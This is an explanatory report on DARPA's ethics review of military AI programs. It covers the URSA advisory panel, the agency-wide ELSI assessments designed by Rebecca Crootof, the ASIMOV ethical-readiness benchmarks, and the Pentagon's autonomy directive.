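Nobody has described the panel as having that power. Root called its input guidance, and Crootof called it suggestions and recommendations. Some performers adopted more of the recommendations than others, which suggests that performers were free to decline them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a DARPA program manager has an outsized role in deciding whether a project starts or ends, though the office director and the agency's director must agree. The panel's influence therefore depended on persuading Root and the engineers. Root seems to have been receptive, and told Defense One that the early analysis was "absolutely essential".

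The National Research Council had outlined a slightly stronger form of review. In its example, a committee of agency staff and, as needed, outside experts could only recommend against funding a proposal or refer it to more senior officials. The National Academies' short summary of the study also lists halting a project as one of a program manager's options. The Living Foundries advisers had no veto either. Their comments reached DARPA's director through the program manager, and DARPA had no fixed procedure for handling a serious problem.

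Root told FCW that harm comes in many forms, from a spoken message to warning shots, and that his program had to understand the range. He hoped warning shots would never be necessary. The panel could have narrowed the program without stopping it by turning that hope into a rule, such as a ban on any probe harsher than a voice or a light unless a human had approved it. Root, Crootof, and Daniels and Williams do not mention such a limit in anything they have published.

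The Council also warned that working closely with engineers, which gives advisers the technical knowledge they need, can lead to "a certain degree of co-optation", in which the way a review is carried out undermines its purpose. Outside advisers may also soften their criticism if they worry that the agency won't keep them on. No one has accused URSA's advisers of this. The best check would be to read their guidance, but their public accounts summarize it without quoting it or citing a published version. DARPA's podcast notes link to four publications from Safe Genes, including two on codes of conduct, but for URSA they link only to the program page.

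### Who spoke for the civilians?

The people with the most at stake were the residents of any future city that American troops might patrol. The National Academies' summary lists noncombatants among the groups whose interests an agency should consider, and the Council suggested that reviewers might bring in representatives of the people a project could affect. Neither Root nor Daniels and Williams mention anyone who had lived in a city under foreign patrol, though lawyers and philosophers can argue on behalf of civilians, and Crootof has written at length about compensation for those harmed in war.

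This would have been hard to arrange, since nobody knew which city it would be. DARPA could still have consulted people who had driven through American checkpoints in Iraq, or aid workers who had served there. They might have known why drivers fail to stop, which is close to the question URSA's software had to answer. DARPA was able to support this kind of work in Safe Genes, whose publications include an introduction to gene drives for lay audiences and a study of how researchers have engaged with communities.

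Volunteers in URSA's experiments would have been better protected than the city's residents. Federal law requires an ethics board to approve government-funded research on human subjects before it begins. No such board would consider the case of a resident whom a drone confronts during a real patrol, because that resident isn't a research subject. If a probe accidentally injured the resident in an otherwise lawful operation, Crootof's article suggests that neither international criminal law nor the rules on state responsibility would provide a remedy.

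## What did DARPA and the Pentagon do with this kind of review afterward?

In 2024, DARPA began asking for a discussion of every new program's ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) while managers were still designing the program. Like URSA's panel, these discussions produce advice, which program managers can decline. The Pentagon's main binding policy on autonomy covers weapons, so it would not have covered most of what URSA's panel worked on.

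### From one panel to the whole agency

In May 2023, DARPA issued a request for information, *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI*, asking outside experts how to build this kind of review into research. It wanted replies of at most four pages on any of eight topics, including how to develop technology that performs in line with ethical and legal standards and what extra concerns arise when people outside the United States use military technology.

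One reply, the Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), proposed that DARPA put numbers on how likely an adversary was to steal, copy or misuse a technology within a given time, and how much damage that could do. DARPA would focus on short-term forecasts so that it could check them and learn how accurate its forecasters were. The think tank also warned that program managers might feel pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion.

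DARPA had decided part of its answer before the replies to the request came in. DARPA's *Visiting Scholar* (2023) advertised a one-year post, and applications closed on June 2, a week before the request's deadline. Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who had very probably sat on URSA's panel, became the first ELSI visiting scholar around January 2024. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, called it the "Year of ELSI".

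DARPA starts about 50 programs a year, according to its *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). The review was a large job for one person, so Crootof trained outside specialists to advise on particular programs. She also had to fit the review into the different procedures of six technical offices.

### What happens in an assessment

Crootof described the procedure to Frazier and colleagues in July 2024. An adviser first makes sure they understand the problem the program is meant to solve and the technical approaches under consideration. The adviser and the program team then discuss what will come up during the research. For example, a team planning animal experiments has regulations to follow, and a team designing a wearable medical device will eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

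Next, they assume that the program meets all its technical goals and that someone uses the result. They identify who would deploy it, who would operate it and whom it would affect, then look further ahead to the countermeasures, supply chains and training it might call for. Finally, the adviser makes recommendations, such as consulting DARPA's lawyers, changing the measures of success, or setting up a working group that includes people the technology would affect. An assessment can therefore lead to a standing panel like URSA's.

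Crootof also published a list of questions for these conversations. They cover error, misuse and vulnerability, who would benefit and who would bear the risks, whether those risks are greater than the ones existing technology creates, and the risks of not building the technology. For URSA, asking who would bear the risks would have directed attention to the person a drone confronts on the street, whom none of the panel's known recommendations covered. But a program team could answer that question without talking to anyone who had lived under foreign patrols.

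DARPA managers already had to answer a standard set of questions about any proposal, including "What are the risks?" Crootof complained that managers could read the risk question narrowly. Someone designing a silent magnetic drive for submarines might list only the reasons it might not work. A broader answer would also cover what the magnetic field does to sea life and whether it could set off mines. In the real program on such drives, the manager had planned research on the environmental effects before Crootof arrived.

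She told Frazier and colleagues that the review would fail if people thought they had "done" ethics after holding the conversation and filling in the worksheet. She wanted everyone on a program to keep raising these questions as the research changed, because a working prototype often differs from the original idea. That aim is sensible but much harder to verify than a worksheet. DARPA could have checked some of its assessments by recording predictions and scoring them later, as the Institute for Progress suggested. Crootof doesn't mention any such scoring in her accounts of the process.

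Both Crootof and Tompkins used ARPANET, the DARPA network that preceded the internet, as an example of the limits of prediction. At a public event in July 2024, Tompkins said that people at the time foresaw online games but never imagined social media, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She wanted programs to produce information that would give policymakers more options than accepting or banning a technology.

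### Does the practice survive?

DARPA meant the post to continue. In *Visiting Scholar* (2024), it sought someone to start in December 2024 or January 2025, and Crootof said in July 2024 that interviews were under way. DARPA does not appear to have announced whether it filled the post, so Crootof is the only publicly known holder. Tompkins has also left, and DARPA has had a new director, Stephen Winchell, since May 2025.

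A job advertisement from a contractor, Strategic Analysis' *Principal Policy Analyst*, is some evidence that DARPA has a permanent ELSI staff. It describes an ELSI team at DARPA under a "Director for ELSI". The advertisement is undated, but its reference number, 25-055, suggests 2025. The analyst would review research programs, train DARPA staff, and act as the link to outside ethics committees on particular programs. Several of the duties concern adversaries who might exploit DARPA's technology, rather than harm that the US military itself might do to civilians. It is not public whether every new program still goes through an assessment in late 2026.

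### In the Moment

DARPA has presented URSA alongside In the Moment, a program about trust in machines that make hard decisions. Its test case is battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties has to choose whom to treat first. Experts disagree about some of these choices, so researchers can't score an algorithm against a set of right answers. DARPA instead wanted to identify the attributes of trusted human decision-makers, represent those attributes mathematically, and measure how closely an algorithm matches them. The program then tests whether a close match makes people more willing to let the algorithm decide.

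People's willingness to delegate to a machine shows that they trust it, but not that they should. DARPA was aware of this and, in an October 2024 podcast episode, *When Should Machines Decide?*, described the aim as AI that people are willing to trust and would not be foolish to trust. There is still a tension with URSA, whose panel wanted a screen that would make the supervisor less likely to defer to the software. An algorithm that seems to share a medic's values could make the medic less inclined to check it.

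A third DARPA program, Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions, takes the opposite approach. It looks for ways to slow people down when they talk with a language model, so that they think critically about its answers. Crootof compared these measures to speed bumps. They have to be annoying enough to work, but not so annoying that people switch to a model without them.

### ASIMOV

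The most ambitious of the later programs is ASIMOV, named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In its 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system behaves in it. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the subject because they are the hardest case. The program pays for tests and simulators but does not build weapons or the software that controls them.

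The teams funded under ASIMOV were to design a scale for each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI: that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA's model was the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. The teams would break each principle into things a computer can record, such as whether a drone keeps out of a forbidden zone. They would then run a weapon's software through many simulated scenes of increasing difficulty.

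An ELSI group advises the program throughout. Its tasks include judging the simulated scenes and reviewing how the tested software behaved "from a human vantage point". DARPA also planned to agree on one of the program's technical measures with the group and military operators. This role is more specific than any described for URSA's panel, but DARPA still promised only to review the group's input.

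The plan was for two phases of 12 months each, with these targets:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios the test can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which the test returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the number of inputs can shrink while the test still works | none | to be decided |

None of these measures shows that a score is ethically right. DARPA's definition of repeatability refers to the "correct" level, but its worked example only counts how many of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score. By that count, a test that gave every weapon the same grade in every scene would be perfectly repeatable but useless. The program therefore depends on its government evaluators and its ELSI group to notice when a consistent score is wrong.

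The New Republic reported that DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The $27 million total is more than the $22.6 million in contracts for URSA's first phase. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven performers: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the research center of the arms maker RTX (formerly Raytheon), Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Arizona State University is working with the Australian team, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

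### What ASIMOV has produced

ASIMOV has almost certainly produced at least one working test. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by researchers from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania, the simulation company Duality and other organizations. The paper credits DARPA's funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels. Duality AI (2025) had also announced that it was working with Kitware and CoVar on ASIMOV.

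The team broke the five principles into 135 things to record. It then wrote simple software for a simulated drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. The researchers ran 215 versions of the scene, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well hidden the equipment was, and how many civilians were nearby and how close. The drone was good at recognizing civilians, enemies and objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians next to them, even in the easier scenes. Diller and colleagues concluded that the drone should not go anywhere civilians were likely to be.

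This result is useful because it separates identifying civilians from taking them into account when acting, two abilities that are easy to confuse. The drone could identify civilians and still disregard them when it acted. URSA's designers concentrated on identification, but a system can be good at that and still be dangerous. The researchers tested only one drone, with software they had written themselves, so they have not yet shown how well the benchmark works on a sophisticated weapon from another maker.

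The scores are also easy to misread. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. A drone's score is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed, and a separate "confidence" figure is the share of tests it passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. On a second run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to 67 percent. Someone who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved. URSA's engineers had wanted to give the supervisor a single number, and doing the same here would be risky.

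In one of the benchmark's examples, "ethical difficulty" depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. Those conditions make a vehicle harder to see, but they don't make the decision about it morally harder. DARPA had said in its call that it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects.

If the contracts began around the December 2024 announcement, ASIMOV's planned 24 months are ending about now. DARPA's program page lists no results or end date, and DARPA does not appear to have said which performers continued to the second phase.

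### Can anyone measure ethics?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". People develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by learning from bad decisions. A computer can practice chess billions of times, but he didn't think it could learn ethics that way.

Asaro's argument is strong against the idea of a machine with a conscience, but ASIMOV requires less than that. A tester can count how often a drone marks a target beside a civilian without deciding whether the drone has moral character. Choosing what to count and how much each failure matters is harder. For this, DARPA took its standards from military doctrine, the law of war and the rules of engagement. These settle some cases clearly but leave much more room for judgment in others, such as how much harm to civilians would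 be excessive for a given military gain.

Later research runs into the same difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) offers a method for weighing ethical considerations against each other in simulations of an imaginary autonomous weapon. It assumes that the weapon can already reliably score proportionality and the protection of its own side's forces. A skeptic like Asaro would doubt that a weapon can reliably score proportionality.

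Other critics objected to who was doing the measuring. A philosopher from a team that DARPA turned down said that paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of AI weapons was like a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. When The New Republic asked Asaro whether it worried him that arms makers might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway." A company that helps write a test does have a conflict of interest, because it has reason to write one its products can pass. DARPA's safeguards are the government evaluators, the ELSI group and a promise to open the tools to the public. That promise may matter most, because it would let outsiders check whether a test is too easy.

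The New Republic also suggested that splitting the money among several teams might mean DARPA's leaders thought the research was a dead end. That is weak evidence, because DARPA routinely pays several teams to work on the same problem. But the program manager, T. J. Klausutis, did express doubt when DARPA announced the contracts, saying, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Crootof told The New Republic that DARPA wasn't assuming a computer could capture ethics, and that it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can. Her reply justifies doing the research, but not relying on the scores before someone has shown that they predict how a weapon behaves outside a simulator.

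### How much of this came from URSA?

The best-documented influence is on Crootof. She told Frazier and colleagues that serving on a program's working group, almost certainly URSA's, had convinced her that such reviews improve technology. She then designed the review process for all of DARPA. She and DARPA have since cited URSA by name as an example of what early review can do.

URSA may also have influenced ASIMOV. In its call for proposals for ASIMOV, DARPA wrote that recent programs had performed better when they built military values explicitly into their technical approach. URSA fits that description, since Crootof has said that the changes to its design helped the system follow the operator's intent. But DARPA did not name the programs or give any figures, so it is unclear whether URSA was one of them. If it was, the evidence from URSA was weak, because DARPA had abandoned the comparison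 that would have tested the advice.

Kitware may be another link. It handled video analysis for URSA, including recognizing a person who reappears, and then won an ASIMOV contract. Diller and colleagues built on earlier work that included a 2022 paper on more ethical ways of re-identifying people, and two of that paper's authors also worked on the new benchmark. Diller and colleagues don't say whether URSA paid for the 2022 research.

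The remaining evidence of URSA's influence is only that later programs resemble it. In the Moment and ASIMOV both have ethics advisers, but so did DARPA's earlier programs in biology, and the National Academies began work on an ethics framework at DARPA's request in 2010. DARPA could well have arrived at an agency-wide review without URSA.

### Civilians whom early review fails to protect

Crootof does not think better design is enough, because she expects accidents however carefully engineers work. She points out that civilians, unlike soldiers, do not knowingly accept that risk. AI may also increase civilian harm that breaks no law, which leaves the injured with nobody to claim against.

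Some lawyers would deal with this by making commanders, buyers and designers criminally liable for negligence. Crootof considers that misguided, because it could undermine the legitimacy of international criminal law, and insufficient, because many accidents involve no negligence. A conviction also doesn't guarantee the victim any money. She wants a system that compensates all civilians harmed in war, whether or not anyone was at fault.

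She also accepts that nobody at DARPA is legally liable for how others use its technology, and thinks nobody there should be. She asks DARPA's staff to take moral responsibility, which means making an effort to foresee harm and reduce it. Her argument needs both parts because designers can make accidents less likely but can't pay for those that happen, and compensation comes too late for someone who has been killed.

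### What binding policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last substantially revised in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one. It covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that this includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. The "supervised autonomy" in URSA's name would therefore not exempt a weapon from the directive.

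The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. Some categories are exempt, including certain defensive systems that a person supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

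The most obvious difference between this review and an ELSI assessment is that officials can stop a weapon by withholding their approval, while an ELSI adviser can only try to persuade. The review also comes later, because DARPA's research usually takes place before formal development, when changing a design is cheap and there may be no weapon to review.

The directive's senior review also differs in coverage. URSA was not a weapons program, and software that only alerts a soldier that someone looks hostile does not select and engage a target in the directive's sense, even if the soldier nearly always agrees with it. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who also applied to work on ASIMOV, feared that soldiers would come to say, "I killed this guy because the computer told me to." The laws of war still bind that soldier, but the design of the alert, the main subject of the URSA panel's known advice,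 could fall entirely outside the directive's senior review.

According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee, said the military was combining AI targeting with self-guided weapons faster than the directive was meant to handle. She told a hearing in May 2026 that the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was due to rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027. The proposed 2027 budget is about 2,000 times what DARPA requested for ASIMOV over two years.
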